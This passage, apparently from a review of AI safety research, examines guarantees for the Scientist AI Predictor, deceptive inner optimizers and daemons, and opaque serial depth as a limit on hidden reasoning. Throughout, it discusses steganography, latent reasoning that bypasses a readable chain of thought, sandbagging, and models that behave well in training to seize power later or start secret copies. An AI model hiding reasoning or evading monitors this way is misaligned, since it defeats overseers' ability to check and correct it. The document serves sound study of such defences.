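Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy ∧ σx ∧ σDₙ) / P₀(σx ∧ σDₙ) = P₀(y ∧ x ∧ Dₙ) / P₀(x ∧ Dₙ) = Pₙ(y | x).

Bengio and colleagues also argue that a loss that rewards consequences cannot be invariant under the swap σ. Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ are equally accurate Predictors, and J gives Q₂ a lower loss only because releasing Q₂ makes inspections by A more common. After the swap, the order must reverse, so J(σQ₂) > J(σQ₁). But if J were invariant, these values would equal J(Q₂) and J(Q₁), so Q₂ would have the higher loss, which contradicts the assumption. They offer this as an informal argument for a typical class of violations, and leave the exact relation between the rule about code and the symmetry for future work.

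The property applies only to futures that are indistinguishable under the prior. "The bank fails" and "the bank survives" rarely have equal probability, and each is tied to thousands of other events, so exchanging them is usually not a shuffle. Some shuffles always exist, because the framework represents chance as uniform random noise, and any rearrangement of future noise is a shuffle. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is strong and hard to verify from a system's behavior.

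### The random walk

The paper illustrates the property with a number z that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the Predictor publishes a probability q(z) that z will move right, and this becomes the actual probability, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4. (The paper's formula has an inequality reversed, but the surrounding text requires this reading.) Every forecast within the limits is therefore correct once published, so accuracy alone does not restrict the Predictor's choice among them. It could use its forecasts to steer z toward any value.

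Now mirror the future. The shuffle flips every bit of future noise and replaces each published q with 1 − q, so that right becomes left and position z becomes −z. The example assumes that the prior treats all possible published forecasts as equally likely, which makes the mirroring prior-preserving. An invariant Predictor then has to satisfy q(z) = 1 − q(−z). With b(z) = q(z) − 1/2 for the push to the right, this becomes

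b(−z) = −b(z), and so b(0) = 0.

Suppose a Predictor tries to steer toward +3 by publishing 3/4 when z is below 3 and 1/4 when z is above 3. The push is then +1/4 at both z = 2 and z = −2, but the equation requires −1/4 at z = −2, so no invariant Predictor can follow this rule.

A Predictor that steers toward 0 publishes 1/4 when z is positive and 3/4 when z is negative. Its push is −1/4 at z = 2 and +1/4 at z = −2, which satisfies the equation. So the symmetry allows steering toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. It also allows a Predictor that pulls z toward +3 when z is positive and toward −3 when z is negative, or one that pushes z away from 0 on both sides. All of these Predictors are goal-directed in some sense.

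More symmetry gives more protection. In a second example, z moves around a ring of K positions from a starting point drawn uniformly at random after release. Rotating the ring is then a shuffle that makes all positions equivalent, so an invariant Predictor cannot drive z toward any particular one. Bengio and colleagues note that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the system's query language can express, but they do not analyze this. The gap is large because few outcomes that people care about are interchangeable like positions on a ring. Staying switched on, for example, has no equally likely alternative that a shuffle could swap it with.

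### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Training could still produce a harmful Predictor by accident, and the paper's main theorem addresses this. The initial weights and the order of the data are random, so repeated runs would produce different Predictors. Let νₜ be the probability distribution of the Predictor after t steps, so that ν₀ is the distribution of the random networks at the start.

The developers first name a harmful event H. They then compare the probability of H if the system releases its answers with the probability if it never answers. Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in log-odds, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)):

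a(Q) = max{0, logit Pₙ(H | release guarded answers) − logit Pₙ(H | release nothing)}.

A Predictor is *dangerous* if a(Q) exceeds a limit A_safe that the developers choose. For example, if H has a probability of 0.001 under silence and the guarded answers raise it to 0.002, a(Q) is about 0.69.

Next, one sorts all Predictors into narrow *loss bands*, so that those in the same band have nearly the same loss. Two quantities describe the dangerous ones:

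- *R_shell* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, among networks drawn from the initial distribution ν₀.
- *C_bad* is a limit on how much training can raise this fraction. In every band B and at every step t, νₜ(dangerous | B) ≤ C_bad · ν₀(dangerous | B).

Theorem 5.26 states that, for every t,

νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

To prove it, split the probability by band and apply the two definitions:

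νₜ(dangerous) = Σ_B νₜ(dangerous | B) · νₜ(B)
≤ Σ_B C_bad · ν₀(dangerous | B) · νₜ(B)
≤ C_bad · R_shell · Σ_B νₜ(B) = C_bad · R_shell.

The last step holds because the probabilities of the bands sum to 1. If at most one network in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the probability that a training run yields a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

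Requirement 5.23 assumes that a finite C_bad exists, and the rest of the proof is algebra. That assumption alone gives little reassurance, since a C_bad of a trillion would also be finite. Reassurance depends on the sizes of C_bad and R_shell, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

The definition of "dangerous" depends only on guarded answers, meaning those that the Guardrail lets through. A Predictor that contains an inner optimizer with bad aims is therefore not dangerous if the Guardrail stops its harmful answers. Errors that happen to produce coordinated harm can also make a Predictor dangerous without any inner optimizer, if the Guardrail lets them through. The theorem bounds the probability that coordinated harm gets past the Guardrail, but it does not show that no inner optimizer forms.

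The definition uses the posterior Pₙ to assess hazards, so a hazard doesn't count if the records contain no evidence of it. The exact posterior must also be safe behind the Guardrail. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate assumption because many individually acceptable releases could add up to a large risk. If the assumption were false, Predictors close to the posterior would probably be dangerous too, and R_shell would be of little use.

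### How rare are coordinated errors?

The case for a small R_shell began as a counting argument. In his talk, Bengio supposed that about one move in a hundred is good at each turn of a game of Go, and that winning takes about a hundred good moves. A player who moves at random then wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He proposed using the negative logarithm of this probability as a score for agency, which gives about 664 bits here. Predictors that could outwit people would have a high score and so make up an extremely small part of the space of all Predictors.

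The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to a mental-health chatbot whose replies the Guardrail screens. Let H be severe psychological harm to 100 initially healthy users. Suppose this requires 100 harmful replies per user to pass the Guardrail, so the Predictor has to underestimate the risk 10,000 times. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error of this kind and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

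(10⁻²)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues say the error rate is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume errors are independent. They are right about the theorem, but the tiny number does assume independence. If 1 percent of Predictors make any given error, the share that make all 10,000 can be anything from zero to 1 percent, depending on how the errors are correlated.

In a neural network, the errors will often occur together, because the same weights produce all the answers. Suppose a fraction e of the Predictors in some loss band contain one mechanism that lowers the estimated risk of every manipulative reply. Each of these Predictors makes all the required errors, so R_shell is at least e, however many errors the harm requires. With e = 10⁻⁶ and C_bad = 1,000, the bound on the probability of a dangerous Predictor is no better than 10⁻³. That might be acceptable for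 some products, but it is far larger than 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

Such a mechanism can be simple. The Guardrail's rule compares the estimated log-odds of harm with and without a release. A network that ignores whether the query includes the release gives the same estimate both times, so the difference is zero and the release goes ahead. If the same rule screened 10,000 replies from a harmful chatbot, this defect would let them all through, and the chatbot would do the planning. Many untrained networks may have this defect. Nobody would deploy an untrained network, but R_shell is the worst case over all loss bands, including those that training passes through only at the beginning.

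The intuition that a random network couldn't carry out a complex plan is also unreliable, because in the bands that matter for deployment, R_shell describes random networks that happen to have very low loss. Such a network is what someone would get by drawing random weights repeatedly until one set predicted the world well. These networks are as unusual as trained ones, and nobody knows how many would contain a planner. Bengio and colleagues recognize that they need dangerous Predictors to be rare at each level of loss, and they offer a structural argument for this, but they have not established it for any specific scenario.

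### The refined bound

An appendix to the paper replaces the two worst-case numbers with a separate estimate for each loss band B:

νₜ(dangerous | B) ≤ exp[ K_B(t) + K_B^μ + ln N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B ].

The four terms have the following meanings:

- K_B(t) is *feature localization*. Training can react to properties such as the size of a network's gradients, and some of them may happen to go along with danger. Selecting for such a property multiplies the share of dangerous networks by at most e to the power K_B(t).
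- K_B^μ is *initialization distortion*, which allows for an initial distribution that favors dangerous networks more than a neutral spread over the band would.
- ln N_H(B) accounts for the number of different error patterns that would each lead to H.
- d_B Ψ_B is *sparsity*. Here d_B is the number of independent ways in which Predictors in the band can vary, roughly the number of possible queries, and Ψ_B measures how quickly a harmful pattern becomes rare as this number grows.

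In the simplest case, errors point in all d directions with equal likelihood and only m of these directions matter for the harm. On average, a share r = m/d of a Predictor's total squared error is then harm-relevant. If danger requires a larger share v, the paper derives

Ψ = ½ [ v ln(v/r) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − r)) ].

For a hypothetical band with d = 10,000, m = 100 and v = 0.05, dΨ is about 206, and the fraction of dangerous networks is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰ before counting the other terms. Those terms may be large. Bengio and colleagues expect K_B(t) to grow in proportion to m, not d, but with m = 100 this could still allow training to multiply the dangerous share by something like e¹⁰⁰. The result therefore depends on the sparsity term being as large as the geometric estimate.

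They identify flat directions as the main reason the sparsity term could be smaller. A *flat direction* is a change to a Predictor that barely affects its loss, and a band contains many networks that differ only along flat directions. If harmful errors lie along them, dangerous networks are common and the sparsity term can collapse. The paper argues that all directions need not be equally likely, as long as the loss detects harmful errors and those errors do not line up with the flattest directions. To help with this, the design reserves a minimum share of the training weight for questions about harm, but that share is spread across all such questions. If harm questions received 10 percent of the weight and only 10,000 out of a billion of them were critical, the critical ones would carry a millionth of the total, and getting all of them wrong might barely affect the loss.

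The single mechanism in the chatbot example affects the formula in the same way. If one network in a million has it, the sparsity term can exceed the distortion and pattern terms by at most ln(10⁶), about 14, however many queries there are.

Training could also raise the dangerous share substantially without any reward for consequences, so the ban on feedback can't by itself keep C_bad small. A long-standing objection to safe predictors is that the network that predicts varied data best may well contain a general planner, for much the same reason search does best in the bit-budget model. Suppose only one random network in ten million in some band has a planner, and one planner in ten is dangerous. R_shell is then 10⁻⁸ if that band is the worst. If gradient descent nearly always finds a planner because planners are easier to reach, a tenth of the trained networks are dangerous. C_bad would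 be about ten million, and the bound would be 0.1. The numbers are invented, and one in ten may be far too pessimistic, because nothing in the training favors a dangerous planner over a harmless one.

### Replies on inner optimizers and hidden knowledge

Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires the same rare pattern of coordinated errors whether harmful answers come from an inner optimizer, an ordinary approximation error or a theory of the world that features a hidden schemer. An inner optimizer also gains nothing in training from manipulating future data, because the dataset is already fixed. The Predictor keeps no memory from one query to the next, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over time.

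A related worry is that the posterior might favor the theory of a hidden malicious agent. The paper answers that a posterior can describe such an agent without being one, just as a detective can describe a murderer's plans. If the evidence supported this theory, the posterior's estimate of harm would rise and the Guardrail would withhold more answers.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting a network to report what it internally represents as true when its outputs might reflect something else. The Scientist AI describes observed facts and latent variables in the same language, so people can ask about hidden causes the same way they ask about visible ones. The Explainer also has to state its reasons, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to each step. An invented rationale that doesn't support its conclusion would make these probabilities inconsistent, which would raise the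 loss.

The authors concede that this is only a partial solution, because a network may hold beliefs that it cannot put into words. An inner optimizer could still give sensible explanations while subtly distorting the answers that matter for safety. They reply that it would have to either reveal itself in the explanations or maintain a pattern of errors that the theorem covers. The second half of this reply relies on R_shell being small, so it is no stronger than the case for that assumption.

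In his talk, Bengio makes a more modest claim about honesty. He argues that a Predictor may fail to report something it has learned, but that with enough data and computation, people can trust it when it is confident. The paper expresses this as *epistemic caution*. With a tolerance of 0.1, a failure is a query to which the Predictor assigns a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or the reverse near zero. Every failure requires a gap of more than 0.05, so failures become vanishingly rare if the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all queries. The paper assumes this convergence, and "rare" refers to the questions people typically ask. The Predictor could still give confident wrong answers to a few unusual questions, and a catastrophe might depend on those.

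Readers who reject the assumption about C_bad can fall back on a weaker result in Appendix A. If the Predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the Guardrail, then

lim a(Qₜ) = a(Pₙ) ≤ A_safe as t → ∞.

This needs no assumption about how training treats dangerous Predictors along the way, but it gives no guarantee for networks trained for a finite time, which includes every real network.

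### Whether a predictor is different from an agent

Critics of the 2025 proposal thought that it distinguished too sharply between agents and predictors. A classifier that grades chess moves can be turned into a chess-playing agent by always playing the move it grades highest. They also doubted that a system able to form hypotheses about everything would form none about itself, and suspected that the safeguards would fail at superhuman levels of ability.

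The best answer in that debate was that an agent's outputs depend on how people will react to them. A manipulative adviser changes his advice if he learns that the client does the opposite of what he says, whereas an honest predictor gives the same answer whatever the client will do with it, except in the case of self-fulfilling forecasts. Training can reward consequences to different degrees. One system might be rewarded for a company's share price over many years, and another might be scored on each answer separately. It seems plausible that agency becomes less likely as training gets closer to the second case.

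Training a network without feedback on outcomes could plausibly make it less agentic, but this is not settled. Such a network may need far more computation to become as good at finding cancer drugs, for example, as one trained with that feedback, and the extra computation might itself produce more agency. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. People will also use the network's answers in predictable ways. If an engineer asks which code to install in a robot and then installs it, the answer affects the world almost directly.

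The 2026 papers avoid part of this dispute. Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and they want to limit the first two while increasing intelligence. Theorem 5.26 defines danger by harm, so it doesn't require a boundary between agents and predictors. But the chess example has become more relevant to LawZero's plans. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said he was extending the design to agents by having the Predictor estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He expects similar guarantees to hold, but the July paper doesn't cover such agents.

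### What LawZero has yet to build

Much of the design exists only as a list of requirements. The paper includes no algorithm for contextualization and no experiments, and it does not test the claim that a Predictor could match the abilities of a language model trained with the same data and computing power. Bengio told Wiblin that building and demonstrating the system would require a lot of engineering, more researchers and more computing power over the next year or two. A full-scale version would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by then.

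In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. LawZero (2026) still described the Scientist AI as in development when it announced that funding. As of early October 2026, no experiment with a trained Predictor appears to be public, but LawZero has promised a post on whether the design "holds up in reality".

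Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper test that developers could run before anyone trains a Predictor from scratch. Developers would take an existing language model, continue its training with contextualized data and the new objective, and compare its honesty and reasoning with those of the original. The results would be evidence about the approach, but the safety argument would not apply to the model, because it would have learned from ordinary human text first.

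## Limiting depth, recurrence and memory in the architecture

A network trained without any reward for consequences might still contain a planner if planning helps it predict. Developers can try to rule this out by choosing an architecture with too few steps or too little memory for a planner to run. This approach began as a guess about which training pressures favor search. Since March 2026, developers have had a measure for it that they can calculate for real models.

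### Penalties on running time and on length

Suppose the bank forecaster must apply the right combination of ten possible corrections to each of 50 kinds of bank. There are 1,024 combinations. A stored table needs 10 bits per kind, or 500 bits, and finding an entry takes about six comparisons. A procedure that tries every combination might fit into 200 bits, but it needs 1,024 evaluations for each bank. With these invented numbers, training would produce the search if it penalized program length and the table if it penalized running time.

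Hubinger and colleagues hypothesized that this holds generally. They describe a learned optimizer as delegating work from training to the trained network, which a time penalty discourages. They also offered a conjecture, which they called speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest *Boolean circuit* that solves a problem can be a learned optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output.

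Actual training doesn't apply either penalty cleanly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what the word means and how gradient descent would select for it. Hubinger uses it to mean the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down. A standard transformer performs the same operations on every pass whatever its weights are, so the architecture limits running time but gives a fast algorithm no advantage over a slower one that also fits.

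Memory raises this limit, because a network that saves intermediate results, as the Sokoban network does, can continue a computation after producing an output. A network that also kept its state between episodes could work on a problem for much longer, though in 2019 Hubinger and colleagues considered such an architecture hypothetical. The Scientist AI's Predictor, by contrast, keeps nothing between queries.

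### Can the smallest circuit contain an optimizer?

Christiano (2018) asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a *daemon*, and the conjecture about circuits grew out of this question. By "daemon" he meant a predictor that has its own goals and predicts well only while that serves them. He suspected that the smallest circuit could not be one, because a daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, and in training the answer is always yes. A circuit with that answer built in would solve the problem with fewer gates, and it could not later decide to predict badly.

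This intuition is hard to prove. The daemon's reasoning might be entangled with the useful computation, or even encrypted, so that no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit. A proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to build it.

Christiano narrowed the claim after an exchange with the researcher Wei Dai. Dai imagined the smallest circuit that reproduces as well as humans do. It would probably aim directly at tasty food and reliable allies, because working out each time how food leads to offspring takes extra gates. It would keep pursuing them even where they no longer lead to offspring. Christiano called this an *upstream daemon*, because its goal leads to good performance. A *downstream daemon* performs well as a means to something else, such as its own survival. Only the downstream kind does reasoning that a smaller circuit could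 skip. Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely but easier to deal with, because developers can test for them in a wider range of situations.

Hubinger then constructed a counterexample, which runs as follows:

- Take a set of N tasks so varied that the smallest circuit with a good average score learns a policy for each task on the spot and then runs it. The tasks might have the form "classify this picture according to these labelled examples".
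- Suppose that on one of these tasks, the policy it learns is deceptive.
- Combine everything into a single task that begins by drawing one of the N tasks at random. The value of a policy π on the combined task is then its average value on the separate ones: V\*(π) = (1/N) Σ V_T(π).
- The required score is unchanged, so the same circuit is the smallest one for the combined task. It behaves deceptively whenever the draw selects the bad task.

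The argument assumes both that such a set of tasks exists and that one of them leads to a deceptive policy. One commenter noted that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property. The proof shows that a problem spread over many tasks can also occur in a single task, not that the problem arises in the first place. Another commenter doubted the first assumption, because a fast program could simply store a good policy for each task. Hubinger replied that storing policies takes too many resources once there are enough tasks, which is similar to the reasoning in the bit-budget model. He also warned that the example doesn't carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning.

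If the assumptions hold, selecting a small circuit gives no assurance about the models it goes on to learn, because the fastest search doesn't generally find the model that runs fastest. Christiano accepted this as a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question, but he didn't give up on penalizing computation. If developers had a search method that was both safe and competitive, people who understood its advantages might prefer forecasts from networks that use the same method internally. Training on those people's judgments would then lead networks to adopt it. He considered it totally unclear whether this would work.

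A hard limit on a network's depth also limits any model that the network builds and runs during a single forward pass, because that model has to fit within the pass and so can't be deeper than the network. This makes a hard limit more useful than a penalty, provided that someone can calculate the limit.

### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, March 2026) provides a way to measure how much serial calculation a model can do without writing it out. It starts from the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a language model writes as text before it answers. In a transformer, results move up from layer to layer and across to later tokens, but never back down. Once a calculation reaches the top layer, the model can continue it only by writing a token and reading it in again at the bottom.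 Any sufficiently long calculation therefore has to pass through text that people can read.

*Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest computation between two such readable points. To define it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a network as a circuit in which each gate counts as one step. A gate may combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger, or it may apply a reasonably smooth function to a single number. The depth of a function f is then

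Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (longest path in C),

where the size of C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, a gigantic lookup table would make almost any function look shallow. Next, one marks certain nodes as readable, including the overall inputs and outputs. For each readable node u, let fᵘ be the function that computes u from the readable nodes before it. Opaque serial depth is the largest Depth(fᵘ).

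Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but every circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound. The main rule for the calculation is that adding up n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because pairs of numbers can be added at the same time, then pairs of these sums, and so on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

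| Part of the network | Steps on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply by a weight (1), apply the activation function (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply (1), add four numbers (2), apply the activation function (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

Widening the layers adds very few steps. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, each sum takes 10 steps instead of 2, and the total rises from 9 to only 25, even though the number of weights between the hidden layers grows from 16 to about a million.

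The same method gives the following upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens the model processes:

| Model | Formula | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Calculating these bounds by hand can take hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that does it in seconds. Its bounds are about 28 percent higher than those calculated by hand, and it needs only the architecture, not a trained model.

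### How depth grows in different architectures

The bound depends much more on how information gets from one token to the next than on the number of parameters. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D is the width of the activations and T is the number of tokens. The last column gives rough values for 50 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, leaving out constant factors.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Illustration |
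|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L (log T + log D) | 1,450 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 1.6 million |
| Latent reasoning over 1,000 steps | 1,000 · L (log T + log D) | 1.45 million |
| Persistent unreadable memory | no bound from L, T and D | – |

In a recurrent network, a calculation that never appears as text can pass from token to token as well as up through the layers, so each additional token can lengthen it. In *latent reasoning*, the model feeds its final activations back into the first layer without turning them into words, so each reasoning step adds the depth of a whole pass. If a model can also store activations and retrieve them in later conversations, such a calculation can continue for as long as people use the model, whereas a memory made of readable text does not add to its depth.

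Under this definition, a network's depth depends on what it computes, not on how engineers run it. Some models, such as Mamba, pass along a hidden state when they generate text, but an equivalent parallel calculation needs far fewer sequential steps, so their depth is only moderately higher than that of a comparable transformer.

All these figures depend on a judgment about which nodes are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests. One is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node's content alone, including questions chosen to find gaps. The other is based on what training optimized the node to do. Tokens that a model learned to use by imitating human writing are likely to keep their ordinary meaning, but heavy training on hard problems could make this less likely.

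### Why planning may need depth

A bound on depth matters for learned optimizers if planning requires many computations in sequence. The standard model of planning under uncertainty is the *Markov decision process*, which the Bellman equation describes. The usual method applies the equation once per time step, working backward from the end, and each application needs the values from the previous one.

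A cleverer method might avoid this sequence, so the argument relies on an unproven conjecture. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps cannot be solved by circuits that are both shallow and reasonably small. If they are right, a 1987 result by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis implies that planning in Markov decision processes is one of these problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this result and infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

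This inference is weaker than it may seem, because the conjecture describes how the required depth grows with problem size and doesn't exclude planning at any particular size. With 1,024 states and 16 actions, for example, one round of the Bellman equation takes about 16 steps: one to multiply by the probabilities, ten to add the products, one to add the reward and four to pick the best action. A circuit with a depth of 11,662 could run more than 700 rounds, although a transformer's fixed sequence of layers couldn't use its depth so freely. The conjecture also concerns exact solutions to the hardest cases, and a harmful plan need not be the best possible one.

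A shallow circuit can plan when each action has only one possible outcome. Planning is then a search for a path through a network of states, and the circuit can build long paths by joining shorter ones in parallel. If it starts with every one-step connection, it can combine pairs of them into two-step connections, then four-step ones, and after ten rounds it has covered paths of 1,024 steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that transformers can determine which points in a graph are connected even if their depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

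### A standard that developers can apply before training

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the idea into a measure for AI companies to report. They worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, and released a first version in September 2026. Their main contribution is a fixed rule for what counts as readable. Outputs qualify, in their term, as *natural-language-rooted* if they meet these conditions:

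- The model first learned to produce them by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Developers have not added outputs without such an origin, such as raw activations or new tokens with no human meaning.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat the outputs as a different kind of data.
- Training does not pass gradients back through the outputs, since this could reshape them into a private code.

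The longest path between such outputs is the *NLS depth* ("natural-language-rooted node"-separated). The third condition rules out a system in which one network is trained to translate activations into long passages of text and another to translate them back. That text doesn't count because it would only carry the activations, though a developer could claim that the system thinks in words.

People can check these conditions from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned use of the model, so a company can set a limit before it spends money on training. An experiment on how informative the model's chain of thought is, by contrast, would require a trained model.

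The drawback is that NLS depth leaves out much of what happens during training. Reinforcement learning might make the chain of thought garbled or misleading without changing the depth. A model might also learn *steganography*, hiding messages in innocent-looking text, perhaps by training on the outputs of a deeper model. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring legible reasoning but worried that companies would then train models to write clean English regardless of what the models were computing. They recommend NLS depth as a supplement to direct tests of the chain of thought.

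Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier 4,490 for the same model. They allow each gate to be any function of two 32-bit values, so each gate can compute more, and they use several shortcuts to tighten the bound. A depth figure therefore means little unless the counting method is stated. For models with secret architectures, they suggest reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated the same way.

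Sheffield and colleagues found that ordinary scaling adds depth slowly. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active on each pass. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to double every three to four years. No open model with a readable chain of thought exceeds a depth of 17,000. A model that took 1,000 latent reasoning steps would multiply its depth by 1,000 at once. A *looped* transformer falls in between. It runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, and repeating the whole pass k times multiplies its depth by k.

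The measure can also raise false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth because each of its 61 layers runs a long normalization procedure twice. Each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. But each run operates on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it couldn't contain a planner. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and hope for a version that also accounts for the amount of computation along a path.

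### DiffusionGemma and the choice of readable steps

*DiffusionGemma*, a text model from Google DeepMind, shows how much depends on what counts as readable. It doesn't write one token after another. It starts with a block of random tokens, the canvas, and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes along the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the tokens it considers likely. In June 2026, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its opaque serial depth in two ways. If the vectors are unreadable, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times the 21,235 of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can read them, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The larger figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.)

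To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors, keeping either the eight most probable tokens at each position or only tokens with a probability above 0.03. The model did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science questions. They then examined its revisions for 800 user prompts. The tokens above the threshold were mostly the final token for that position, a similar one or a neighbor. Many of the top eight made no sense, because the model was often nearly certain of its first choice and the other seven were close to arbitrary.

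This is good evidence that the model rarely uses its vectors for hidden reasoning, at least on these tasks, but it doesn't guarantee the same of a model trained differently. Engels and colleagues attribute the result partly to a design that keeps the vectors close to the representations of real tokens, and warn that extensive training on outcomes could make the vectors much more opaque. Reading each revision also doesn't explain how the model got from one to the next, since every token can change every time.

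Sheffield and colleagues count DiffusionGemma as a model with high depth regardless of these experiments, because it did not learn its vectors by imitating anything people can read. They value this kind of research but doubt that it can replace a chain of thought, and they expect it to work less well on larger models. Their rule is stricter here, and developers can apply it before training, whereas the experiments require a trained model but are more informative about it.

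### OpenAI's statement about Astra

Depth became a public issue in September 2026, when The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, uses "recurrent depth". Fortune (2026) wrote that part of the model's reasoning was therefore no longer in natural language. Within hours, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded in a statement that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*).

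If this is accurate, Astra doesn't reason in activations over thousands of tokens. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a number or check it. GPT-4 is also an old point of comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think the models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. On their trend for open models, even doubling the depth would equal three to four years of ordinary scaling.

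OpenAI has reportedly documented a substantially less monitorable chain of thought in Astra than in earlier models. Greater depth could be one cause, but the public evidence doesn't settle this. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress the chain of thought. It adds hidden computation before each token, as extra layers would, and a model that does more work per token may need to write less. Building a larger model could have the same effect.

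The episode also shows that developers did not limit depth for the sake of safety. The essay *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that they adopted the written chain of thought to make models more capable, and that its value for safety was a coincidence. If another architecture reasons better or more cheaply, developers will have to give up that advantage to keep the limit.

### What a depth limit leaves possible

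If the bound is correct, the network can't perform a calculation that needs more sequential steps than the bound allows unless part of the calculation passes through a readable step. This may be enough to guard against some kinds of misconduct. Sheffield and colleagues argue that starting a secret copy of a model inside a company, or behaving well in training to gain power later, would probably require a long process of developing and revising a strategy. A shallow model would have to do much of this reasoning in its chain of thought.

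However, a wide search needs little depth. A network can evaluate many candidates at once, and picking the best of n takes only log₂ n steps. Gemma 3 1B selects one token from a vocabulary of 262,144 in 18 such steps, and choosing among a million plans would take 20. The network's size, not its depth, limits the number of candidates. Leela's network, for example, looks several moves ahead in a single pass through 15 layers.

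Steering without search requires even less depth. The forecaster that raises its next figure whenever withdrawals fall short of the last one needs only three steps: a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition. Removing its memory wouldn't stop this, because the previous day's withdrawals are recorded outside the model and reach it as an input. Learned heuristics with harmful effects also fit easily into a shallow network.

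A depth limit also allows search in the chain of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want systems that reason at length, as long as people can follow the reasoning. The limit therefore prevents some learned optimizers from forming and forces others to work in text that people can read. The safety of the second group depends on someone reading that text and on the text meaning what it appears to mean.

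Systems of many models need a separate limit. A thousand shallow agents that exchange messages in plain text have the same NLS depth as one of them. If deep recurrent models exchanged activations instead of text, far more computation would be hidden, but NLS depth might barely change. Sheffield and colleagues propose also tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

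The biggest gap is that nobody knows how deep a dangerous optimizer has to be. An upper bound on a model's depth is conservative, because the true depth can only be lower, but there is no threshold to compare it with. Gemma 3 27B's bound of 11,662 might be far too little for a dangerous plan or more than enough. Developers could look for a threshold by measuring what models of different depths can do without a chain of thought. Such tests are hard to interpret, since a model may fail because it lacks the ability, because it doesn't try when it can't write out its reasoning, or because it deliberately underperforms. Training the model for the test removes some of this ambiguity but may give it new abilities.

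## Bounding the effect of an optimizer that may be present

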